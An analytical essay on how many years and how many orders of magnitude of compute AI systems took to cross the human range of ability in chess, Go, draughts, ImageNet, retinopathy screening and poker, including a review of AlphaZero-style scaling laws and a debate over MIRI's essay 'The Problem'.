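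Much of that contrast comes from what "untrained" means. In the ImageNet test, a person or program sees a photograph and gets five guesses at its category, out of a thousand. The untrained people were five volunteers (the AI Impacts researchers and a few friends), who took as long as they liked and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. Unlike someone who has just learned the rules of chess, they had been practising the main skill, recognising objects, since infancy. They mainly lacked knowledge of the categories. Asher Ellis, who dated further crossings in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, cites an analysis which found that most of the mistakes people make on ImageNet come from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category exists. A toddler would be a fairer counterpart to the chess beginner, but nobody knows when a machine first matched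 a toddler at recognising objects.

AI started at an even higher level in detecting diabetic retinopathy. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson 2018) compares systems by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. Fourteen ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first algorithm, from 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the specialists did but raised more false alarms. The twenty years in the table therefore cover only the last step to expert level, not the range of the whole population. Johnson writes that this step took "around ten years", but the dates given are 1996 and late 2016.

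### The high ends

AI Impacts ends the chess crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. Many people would end it in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40. AI Impacts doesn't use that date because a single six-game match is too small a sample to show that the winner is stronger overall.

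That choice compares ratings from separate pools, since Rybka's comes from a list of programs and Kasparov's 2851 comes from FIDE's list of people. The resulting error is probably tolerable. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957, when they were rated 800, and 2006, when they reached 2902, so a mismatch of 100 points would move the end date by a little over two years.

Chess programs kept improving at much the same pace afterwards. The best one had a rating of 3558 in July 2020, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. By then, programs had passed Kasparov by about a third of the width of the human range. If that range were only a tiny part of the scale on which chess programs improve, we would expect them to have passed him by many times its full width.

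AI took between 38 and 51 years to cross the human range in draughts, counting from 1956. The earliest end date is 1994, when Chinook, a program by Schaeffer's team, played six drawn games against Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him in a match. AI Impacts therefore describes Chinook only as close to the best human. The latest possible end date is 2007, when Schaeffer's team worked out perfect play from the starting position, which guarantees at least a draw against anyone.

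Grace dates the end of the Go crossing more carefully. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, which is again a small sample. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points by Elo's formula. The new version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the old one was more than 363 points weaker than he was. In that case, the old version would have won fewer than 11% of its games against him. That is hard to believe after it won the match, so 2017 is a solid date.

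In StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa and seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa concludes only that AlphaStar was at a high professional level, and adds that it compares less favorably with humans if it can't issue commands faster than they can. The 1998 start date is for the original StarCraft. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so AI can't have taken more than eight years to get from beginner level to MaNa's in that game. It's debatable whether StarCraft II should count as a new task, since the two games are similar and programmers had learned a good deal from the first.

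The estimate for the top of the human range on ImageNet comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, had two annotators learn many of the categories, and the better one misclassified 5.1% of 1,500 images. The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way, so that annotator's true error rate could have been as low as 4.0%. The system that AI Impacts counts as the first to do better had an error rate of 4.5%, which is within that margin. The annotators had also practised on only a few hundred images. AI Impacts says nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person could do, because hardly anyone pursues ImageNet as a skill.

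It is also odd to call any system superhuman on this test, because people wrote the answer key. As a reader pointed out, a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with the human labellers, and Ellis reports that around 6% of the labels are wrong.

The 2016 date for retinopathy rests on a study in which one Google algorithm matched eight doctors, with a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%. Later evidence makes 2016 look early as the date when algorithms in general became better than doctors in ordinary clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

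Most of these errors are in the same direction. For draughts, StarCraft, ImageNet and retinopathy, the end date is when a machine roughly matched a strong human, and it may have passed the best human only later. If the dates for the low end of the human range are right, the true crossing times are somewhat longer than those in the table.

### Other starting points

The starting point affects the number of years far more than any of this. In the next table, the end dates stay nearly fixed while the low end of the range moves up.

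| Task | Starting level | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Human beginner | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Go | Below children playing with a heavy handicap | mid-1990s | 2016 | about 20 |
| Go | Early tree-search programs | about 2009 | 2017 | about 8 |
| Go | No win yet against a professional | late 2015 | March 2016 | about ½ |
| Chess | Beginner (800) | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Chess | Average player (1500) | about 1973 | 2006 | 33 |
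| Chess | Professional level (2200) | about 1990 | 2006 | 16 |
| Chess | A strong professional (2400) | about 1994 | 2006 | 12 |
| ImageNet | Worst of the five volunteers | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| ImageNet | Median volunteer | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Best volunteer | about 2013 | 2015 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows come from Alexander, who used them on Slate Star Codex to show how quickly AI can seem to finish crossing the range. His end date is AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. The 2009 row starts from programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. These programs play a position out to the end many times with partly random moves, track which first moves win most often, and simulate those more. Someone who thinks earlier programs hardly played Go will estimate that the crossing took eight years, while Grace estimates more than thirty.

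The intermediate chess dates are estimates that assume programs gained 43 rating points every year. That rate implies a rating of about 2,500 in 1997, which roughly matches the home-computer programs of the time but not Deep Blue.

Chess programs took 12 to 16 years to get from professional level to the human record, while Go programs took between six months and two years. This is partly because Go programs improved unusually fast at the very end. Another reason may be that, as Grace notes, the top ranks in Go are closer together than the lower ones, so programs had less distance to cover between a weak professional and a champion.

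In draughts, counting from a stronger player than a beginner hardly shortens the time. Samuel's program won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. Schaeffer thought Nealey's tournament results never justified his reputation as a master, so Nealey was a strong local player rather than a professional, but he was far better than a beginner. The draws with Tinsley came 32 years after that game.

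Estimates for poker vary widely with the variant and the standard used for the top of the human range. For limit hold 'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes, Ellis counts 18 years, from a "better than average" program in 1997 to Cepheus, which its developers presented as unbeatable in 2015. That is a stricter standard than being better than the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, lost narrowly to two professionals but beat a team of six, and using it as the endpoint would give about ten years. In no-limit hold 'em, professionals won more chips than the program Claudico in 2015, but the margin was not statistically significant. Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017.

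AI Impacts estimates that AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker *Jeopardy!* champion to beating the best players, which IBM's Watson did in 2011. It expects the full human range to be at least four times as wide, a guess based on other games, and so suggests that AI took at least a decade to cross it.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human in three days. This much-quoted figure doesn't belong in the table because it is the training time of one system, which its developers could build only after decades of work by the field. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, excludes such cases for this reason and counts the time from the first artificial system at a minimal level to the first superhuman one. The post acknowledges that training times like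 this might be more relevant to how fast a future general system crosses the range.

On the professional rows, which are the relevant ones for the testing window, the record runs from half a year to 16 years.

### The dispute over *The Problem*

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that human extinction is the expected result of building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. Part of the argument is that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. It cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. In Go, it says, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

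That is about right for Go but not for board games in general, since chess programs took more than a decade to cross the same range. But the argument that followed was about the essay's broader claim that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it, and that this pattern is almost too common to mention.

Greenblatt replied that this seems false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, telling whether a picture contains a dog, and buying things on the internet. He wrote that it could be made mostly true of Go by defining the task as beating one of the top 1,000 professionals, but that this would be a cherry-picked definition of playing Go at all. He also asked whether "very soon afterwards" meant typically within ten years and often within a few.

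A commenter who defended the essay's basic point agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic and that Greenblatt was right on one level, because Go took about eight years from 2009 and chess took about forty from the mid-1960s. The commenter still maintained that people wrongly think skilled humans are near the top of what is possible.

The same commenter also defended the original wording, relying on the essay's phrase "narrow domains". Suppose someone needs a dog detector with an error rate below 10%. The 2012 ImageNet winner, at 15.3%, can't do that job. The first system that can will also be faster and cheaper than a person and will never get tired, so for the buyer AI goes from useless to clearly better in one step.

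This changes what is being compared, so it doesn't support the sentence, though it is a fair description of how automation often looks to an employer. Computers were faster and cheaper than people at labelling pictures long before they were accurate enough to be useful, so the speed advantage doesn't begin when AI enters the human range. None of the five volunteers would meet a 10% error threshold either, since the best had an error rate of 11%. Defining the task so that only people near the top of the range can do it leaves almost none of the range to cross.

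The commenter suggested saying instead that once AI becomes at all competitive with human professionals, within a handful of years people usually can no longer compete. This is a much better claim. Go and no-limit poker fit it well, and *Jeopardy!* fits it too. Chess doesn't, because it took 12 to 16 years. Retinopathy doesn't either, because the first algorithm was already close to the specialists, but it took two decades for another to match them. "Usually" may be about right, though there are only a few cases to judge from.

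Someone else in the discussion thought that AI Impacts' data support the claim "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years". The claim is roughly right if the time is measured from professional level, but not from beginner level, since ImageNet is the only one of the six cases that took less than ten years. The two sides agreed more about the history than the exchange suggests, and disagreed mostly about whether a few years of near-human AI would change the danger.

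### What six cases can support

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, its index of these studies, lists five cases, four of which are games. It omits ImageNet, where AI crossed the range quickly. AI Impacts warns that the best-documented examples are board games and that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. Grace made the same point in 2015. Programs for Go, chess, poker and backgammon use different algorithms, but the problems are similar enough that, in her words, "they could easily all be exceptions." She estimated that AI took about two decades to cross the range in backgammon, half as long as in chess.

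Games are overrepresented because they have ratings, tournaments and dated matches. Ellis tried to measure crossing times for five very different tasks but largely gave up, because for some of them researchers only test programs against experts. Nobody records when a poker program first beats a bad player. Ellis's figure for summarising text, 14 years from beginner to average, doesn't really measure the crossing of one range, because it starts with programs that pick out important sentences and ends with programs that write new ones.

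This selection probably makes the range look wide. A reader of Grace's post suggested that competitive pastimes like chess may be popular because people can get so much better at them with training. The reader compared this to training a general language model further on British history. Its answers on that subject would improve enormously, perhaps by as much as the field would otherwise have taken 20 years to achieve, but its general ability would hardly change. If the AI systems that matter improve mainly in general ability, the crossing times in games overstate how long those systems will take to cross the human range.

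Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. The table contains only tasks where AI has finished, or nearly finished, crossing the range, so it leaves out slow crossings that are still going on. Robotic manipulation is one omission. When AI Impacts looked into it, one roboticist estimated that grasping in general had come less than 1% of the way to human level in twenty years. Grace's 2015 examples of gradual progress included machine translation and driving, which were then somewhere in the middle of the range.

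Crossings that began later tend to be shorter: 38 and 49 years for the games that programs entered in the 1950s, over 30 for Go, 20 for the two tasks from the 1990s, and 3 for ImageNet. Crossings may be speeding up, but this trend is limited evidence of that, because the list dates from 2020 and includes only completed crossings. A task that AI entered in 1998 could appear only if its crossing took 22 years or less.

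The crossing in draughts ended in 1994 and the one in chess in 2006. The other four all ended between 2015 and 2018, each completed by a deep neural network, so their lengths depend almost entirely on when they started. If the same methods, and the hardware to train them, had arrived ten years earlier, the crossings in Go and StarCraft would presumably have been about ten years shorter, although the gap between human beginners and champions would have been the same.

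## How much compute separates a beginner from a champion in chess?

Chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner level to the human record. We can also estimate the width of that range in test-time compute, which is the relevant kind because a classical chess program does nearly all of its computing during the game. (Programs that learn by playing, such as AlphaZero, came later.)

### How search turns compute into strength

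A classical program chooses a move by searching a tree of possible moves. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, down to some depth. Chess programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. At the bottom of the tree, the program scores each position with a formula that counts the pieces and adjusts for factors such as king safety. It then works back to the top, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

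Each extra ply multiplies the work. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player has ten possible moves, so looking four plies ahead means scoring 10,000 positions and looking six plies ahead means scoring a million. Real chess positions usually offer 30 to 40 moves. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes how programs avoid most of this work. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. At best, this reduces the number of positions to about its square root, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about six instead of 30 to 40. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply, which brings the factor below two at the risk of occasionally missing something.

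If each ply multiplies the work by *b*, searching *d* plies takes compute proportional to *b*^*d*, so depth grows with the logarithm of compute. If each ply also adds the same number of rating points, then

**points per doubling of compute = points per ply ÷ log₂ *b***

If each extra ply adds 200 rating points and takes six times the compute, which is 2.58 doublings, then each doubling adds 200 ÷ 2.58, or about 77 points. A program therefore needs exponentially more compute to keep gaining rating points at a steady rate.

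### Measured gains per doubling

Researchers usually measure how much playing strength a chess program gains from more compute by having it play a copy of itself that searches deeper or gets more time. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the early tests. The chess machine Belle gained 246 rating points per ply in 1982 and 217 in 1983. At six times the work for each extra ply, those gains equal 95 and 84 points per doubling of compute. Two other programs, TechMate and Zugzwang, played with handicaps in time or speed and gained 156 and 109 points per doubling.

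Heinz considers all of these results too noisy to rely on. Belle's matches, for instance, lasted only 20 games each, and a score of 75% over 20 games suggests a lead of 191 points, with a 95% confidence range of about 40 to 480 points. In his own experiment, the commercial program Fritz 6 played itself with one side searching one ply deeper, for more than 1,000 games at each step from a depth of 5 plies to 12. As both sides searched deeper, the side with the extra ply won less often and drew more, and this time the decline was statistically significant.

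The 30 to 60 points per doubling that Grace compared with her estimate for brains come from much stronger programs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) took the figure from a rating list on which versions of the program Rybka, playing 40 moves in 40 minutes, had ratings of roughly 2,900 to 3,100, already above the human range. The figure is also for doubling the number of processors, which chess programs can't fully use. Grace mentions a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40.

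*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a blog post from July 2021, shows how strongly the gain from more compute depends on playing strength. Its author took Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, halved its compute twelve times, and had each version play the next one down. At full strength it examined 17.5 million positions per move, equivalent to playing 40 moves in 15 minutes on an older home computer. The table groups the twelve steps into three sets of four.

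| Program | Rating | Time or depth | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982–83 | about 1,400 to 2,000 | fixed depths, 3 to 9 plies | 77 to 95 |
| Stockfish 8 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 4,300 to 68,000 positions per move | 225 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2,802 to 3,205 | 68,000 to 1.1 million positions per move | 101 |
| Stockfish 8 | 3,205 to 3,302 | 1.1 to 17.5 million positions per move | 24 |
| Rybka | about 2,900 to 3,100 | 40 moves in 40 minutes | 30 to 60 (processors) |

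Gains are large at the bottom because a very shallow search misses simple threats. A program that looks one ply ahead will take a defended pawn with its queen, but searching one ply deeper reveals the recapture. At the top, programs mostly draw with each other, which limits how far apart their ratings can be. Regan suggests that ratings may have a ceiling. If today's best program could draw 10% of its games against any opponent, however strong, it would always score at least 5%, so by Elo's formula no opponent could be rated more than about 510 points above it.

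Self-play also exaggerates gains. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3, but on a rating list with many different programs the gap was only 379. The Stockfish and Belle figures in the table may be too high for the same reason, though correcting for this wouldn't remove the difference between 225 and 24 points per doubling.

### From 800 to 2882

The gap between AI Impacts' beginner level and Carlsen's record is 2,082 points. At a constant 60 points per doubling of compute, a program would need about 35 doublings, or 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs), to cross it. At 30 points per doubling, it would need about 69 doublings, or 21 OOMs. At these rates, the 682 points from professional level to the record would take between 3.4 and 6.8 OOMs.

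These widths are enormous, but they assume that a rate measured above the human range holds down to beginner level, where each doubling of compute adds much more to a program's rating. Stockfish 8 went from a rating of 1,903 to the human record of 2,882 with about 4.5 doublings, or 1.3 OOMs. Going from professional level to the record took only about 1.1 OOMs. The blog post has no figures for weaker versions, but the full width for this program can't be much more than 5 OOMs, because it reaches the record by examining about 94,000 positions per move and can't examine fewer than one.

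Data on search depth also suggest a narrower range. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, one poster reports that a second ply added 416 points and a fourteenth only 105, with error bars of about 55 points. Going from one ply to eleven added 2,061 points, almost exactly the width of the population range. If each ply multiplies the work by six, the ten extra plies take about 8 OOMs more compute. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page cites an estimate for a later program, ProDeo, of a factor of only about two per ply, which would reduce the increase to 3 OOMs.

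So the width of the human range in compute depends on the program. The range is narrower for better software, which gains more strength from each doubling of compute within it. The estimate of 21 OOMs is best treated as an example of extending a constant rate too far, while 10 OOMs may be reasonable for programs that use extra compute less efficiently than Stockfish.

Experts also went wrong when they extended such rates over much shorter distances. Around 1990, the developers of the chess machine Hitech concluded from self-play that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that searching 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed beyond 30, would give a rating of 3400. Regan estimates from the quality of Deep Blue's moves that it played at about 2850 in 1997, give or take 190 points,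 which he places between the two forecasts.

### New programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

Chess programs improved through both faster hardware and better software. Changing one while holding the other fixed separates their effects. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which has the same author as the Stockfish post, tests how a modern program would have done on old machines. The author had Stockfish 8 play thousands of games at reduced speeds, both against itself and against older programs with known ratings, and looked up which machines ran at those speeds. Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's peak rating on a 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994. Three years later, Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov. The author estimates that better software was worth 2 to 3 OOMs of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

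In the 2021 post, the author measured processor speeds more directly and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their time reached that level only in about 2006. The new date is still uncertain. By the post's figures, Stockfish needs about 83,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, and a 386 processor from 1989 could examine 1,000 per second, which would have been enough at three minutes per move. The author warns that matching speeds to years this far back can be off by a factor of a few, and that very old machines may not have had enough memory.

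Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is over 400,000 times as many as Stockfish needs to play at roughly the same strength. Deep Blue's special chips reduced the compute needed to examine each position, so the saving in compute is smaller than that. Regan reports a similar result from another experiment, in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster.

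The same author tried the opposite experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), running Rebel 6.0, an old program from one of the strongest families of the 1980s and 1990s, on a modern machine against a then-current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Stockfish is stronger but not by how much, because Elo's formula gives no finite gap when one side never scores.

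The author then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Version 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match version 13. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, and giving version 3 eight times as much compute improved it by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on the rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's tests. The author concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms 50–70%.

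This seems to overstate hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they should consist entirely of software progress, and the 189 points from faster machines are additional. Hardware would then account for 189 of 568 points (33%) by the rating list, or 189 of 820 (23%) by the team's tests. Counting doublings gives a similar share of 38%, since software was worth five doublings and hardware three. All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the author only assumes that the result holds for longer ones.

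Grace looked at a longer period and found that chess programs had gained around 50 points per year for four decades. The evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of this gain, though she calls the estimates very noisy. In 2008, for example, the Swedish rating list moved to faster machines just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The list shows one big jump, and you can see that both changes contributed only by comparing it with other lists.

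Thompson and colleagues seem to credit hardware with far more. They collected 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in compute explained 88% of the differences in strength, which they say leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But hardware and software both improved steadily over the same period, so the programs with the most compute also had the best software. Fitting strength to compute alone therefore attributes much of the software's contribution to hardware. The experiments that hold either hardware or software fixed are better evidence, and in them hardware accounts for half or less of the improvement.

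### Why the crossing took decades

According to Thompson and colleagues, the compute that chess programs used grew by 38% per year, or 0.14 OOMs. That amounts to about 7 OOMs, or 23 doublings, from 1957 to 2006. Programs gained 2,102 points in that time. Hardware would have supplied about 1,400 of those points at 60 points per doubling, or about 700 at 30 points per doubling. Better software must have supplied the rest, between a third and two thirds of the gain, which fits Grace's estimate of about half.

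For the programs that crossed it, the range of human ability in chess was wide in test-time compute, but the crossing took decades because compute grew by only about a seventh of an OOM per year. Without better software, crossing a range of 10 OOMs at that pace would have taken more than 70 years, compared with 10 years if compute had grown by a full OOM per year.

Go offers a rough check on this explanation. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess. But the compute used by Go programs doubled every year from 1990 on. That is 0.3 OOMs per year, about twice the rate in chess, and Go programs also improved about twice as fast, by 84 points per year compared with 38. The data are probably too weak to support so close a match, because compute explains only 49% of the differences in strength among Go programs,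 and the researchers had to infer many ratings from handicap games. The data also include AlphaGo and its successors, which got much of their strength from training.

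## How steeply does playing strength rise with compute in AlphaZero-type systems?

Unlike classical chess programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero does most of its computing before the game, by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a single algorithm, given only the rules, went from random to superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. Researchers have since trained hundreds of small systems of the same type with different amounts of compute, so for a few games we have fairly direct measurements of how much training compute it takes to gain a given number of rating points.

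### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the Go program learns:

1. A neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning.
2. The program searches ahead from that position. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average result of every move along the line.
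3. The program plays one of the moves that the search tried most often, and repeats the process until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network. Its move probabilities shift toward the share of simulations that went to each move, and its estimates of winning chances shift toward the actual results.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

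Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the network assigns to it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P and a low n. It shrinks as n grows, so the search starts with the moves the network rates as most probable and shifts toward those with the best average results.

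Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of only 10%, but the move leads to strong positions, so the search tries it in 60% of its simulations. Training then pushes the network's 10% toward 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the move a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

The network starts with random settings, so the first games consist of random moves. A new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could replace that version in self-play.

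Developers can increase training compute by generating more self-play games and using a larger network, or increase test-time compute by running more simulations per move in a real game.

### Why Elo rises with the logarithm of compute

Elo's formula has an equivalent form in which each player has a strength γ, and player A's expected score against player B is

E = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

The two forms agree if a player's rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. Now suppose that strength grows as a power of training compute C, so that γ is proportional to C^α. Taking logarithms gives

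rating = 400α × log₁₀ C + a constant

Each OOM of compute therefore adds 400α points, and a range of ΔElo points has a width of

**width in OOMs = ΔElo ÷ 400α**

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also notes that when ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law. If the exponent α is below 1, ten times the compute gives less than ten times the strength.

α = 1 describes a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two of every three numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this case as a reference for AI agents built on language models. Independent attempts at a task gain exactly 400 points per OOM, so a steeper curve means that an agent gains more from its compute than it would from repeated attempts.

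*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the equation beyond two-player games, to systems that learn a task alone, by comparing their results as if they had played each other.

### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the slope for Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He chose Hex partly because its board is easy to resize. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had those for each board size play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. All the training took about 500 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

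In each training run, the network's rating followed an S-shaped curve, staying near the level of random play for a while, then climbing, then leveling off. Jones took the highest rating that any run had reached at each amount of training compute, and these ratings make up the compute frontier.

Along the rising part of the frontier, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points. One slope fitted all seven board sizes, but larger boards shifted the frontier to the right, so that perfect play required about seven times as much compute for each extra row and column. The frontiers for small boards also predicted those for larger boards well, which is some reason to expect the slope to hold on boards bigger than 9×9.

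On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart, so going from one to the other takes about 4 OOMs of compute. This estimate doesn't require extrapolation, because the best networks matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of that size. Human beginners who know the rules play better than random, and no human can play better than perfectly, so for these systems the human range on this board must be less than about 4 OOMs wide.

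Elo ratings can mislead if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but A doesn't tend to beat C. Jones checked for this by having every snapshot play the same top-rated opponent. The slope was 600 points per order of magnitude of compute instead of 500, but the data were noisier, because Elo's formula implies that a random player should win only about one game in 100,000 against a perfect one, and Jones could run only 64,000 games per snapshot.

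Jones noticed that a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its games, as in the game with random numbers. He suggested that each network might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning, though he thought the match could be a coincidence. The match is also inexact, since a slope of 500 points corresponds to an α of about 1.3, at which a network with twice the compute wins about 71% of games. Hex networks therefore gained somewhat more from their compute than they would from independent tries.

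### Training compute and thinking time

Jones also varied how much search a trained network used in its games. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until the search was down to a single position. This implies that a tenfold increase in test-time compute added about 430 points, or 130 per doubling, within the limits of what search could add. That is within the range of 24 to 225 points per doubling that Stockfish 8 gained in chess.

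The trade-off surprised him, because he had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute at test time than in training. He attributes it to the fact that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up. But the two factors multiply very different amounts of compute, since training happens once and uses an enormous number of operations, while a single move uses few. Someone who wants to win one match can therefore gain strength with less total compute by searching longer, while someone who wants to play a billion games should put more compute into training.

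The effect of search can be as large as the range of human ability. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Search raised the network from slightly below the level of the first published version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, to far above any human.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small chess network trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. These ratings come from games against versions of Stockfish 13, so they aren't directly comparable with FIDE ratings. Still, the same network plays roughly like an average club player or better than any human in history, depending on how long it searches. If a move without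 search counts as one evaluation, the gain is about 320 points per OOM of test-time compute.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the experiment with two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and at most 288 in Pentago.

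The researchers trained networks of different sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until play was nearly perfect. In both games α was 0.55, or 220 points per OOM, less than half the slope in Hex.

Neumann and Gros don't know why their slope is so much lower. They suggest it may be because the games differ, or because Jones made his networks both wider and deeper while they changed only the width.

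The choice of game may matter less, since Connect Four and Pentago are very different yet have the same slope. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because Jones adapted his program to small boards, while Neumann and Gros deliberately kept mostly to default settings. Neumann and Gros caution that their main finding is the power law, not the exact value of α, which better settings could change.

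They also measured the effect of network size. When networks were trained long enough that training time didn't limit their strength, a tenfold increase in size added about 350 points, or 105 per doubling. The best size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power of about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes to more self-play. It was better to train a larger network and stop long before it had finished improving than to train a smaller one for longer.

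### The width of a 2,000-point range

The table applies these slopes to 2,000 points, about the gap between a chess beginner and Carlsen's record, and to the 682 points between professional level and that record.

| Source of the slope | α | Points per OOM | Width of 2,000 points | Width of 682 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 500 | 4.0 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
| Drawing random numbers | 1 | 400 | 5.0 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
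| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 9.1 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |

The slope in small games may differ from the slope in chess or Go, because small games have a ceiling at perfect play that small networks can reach, and the networks in these experiments were tiny compared with AlphaZero's. The number of points between a human beginner and a champion also differs from game to game. At the historical slope for Go programs, 246 points per OOM, a 2,000-point range would be about 8 OOMs wide, though better software accounts for part of that slope.

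On these slopes, the range from professional level to the record spans 1.4 to 3.1 orders of magnitude of compute. A well-funded project could cross it quickly, whichever slope is more accurate.

### Where the power law may come from

Extending a slope to other games would be safer if we knew why it exists. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tests an explanation borrowed from research on language models. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. On this theory, a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with those that come up most often, and each takes up the same amount of its capacity. A network ten times larger learns ten times as many pieces, but the additional ones help less and less because they come up less often.

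The frequency of positions in board games follows a similar law. Every game contains the starting position, but games then branch out, so most later positions are rare. The researchers found this pattern even in games of random moves, which suggests that it comes from the rules rather than players' strategies.

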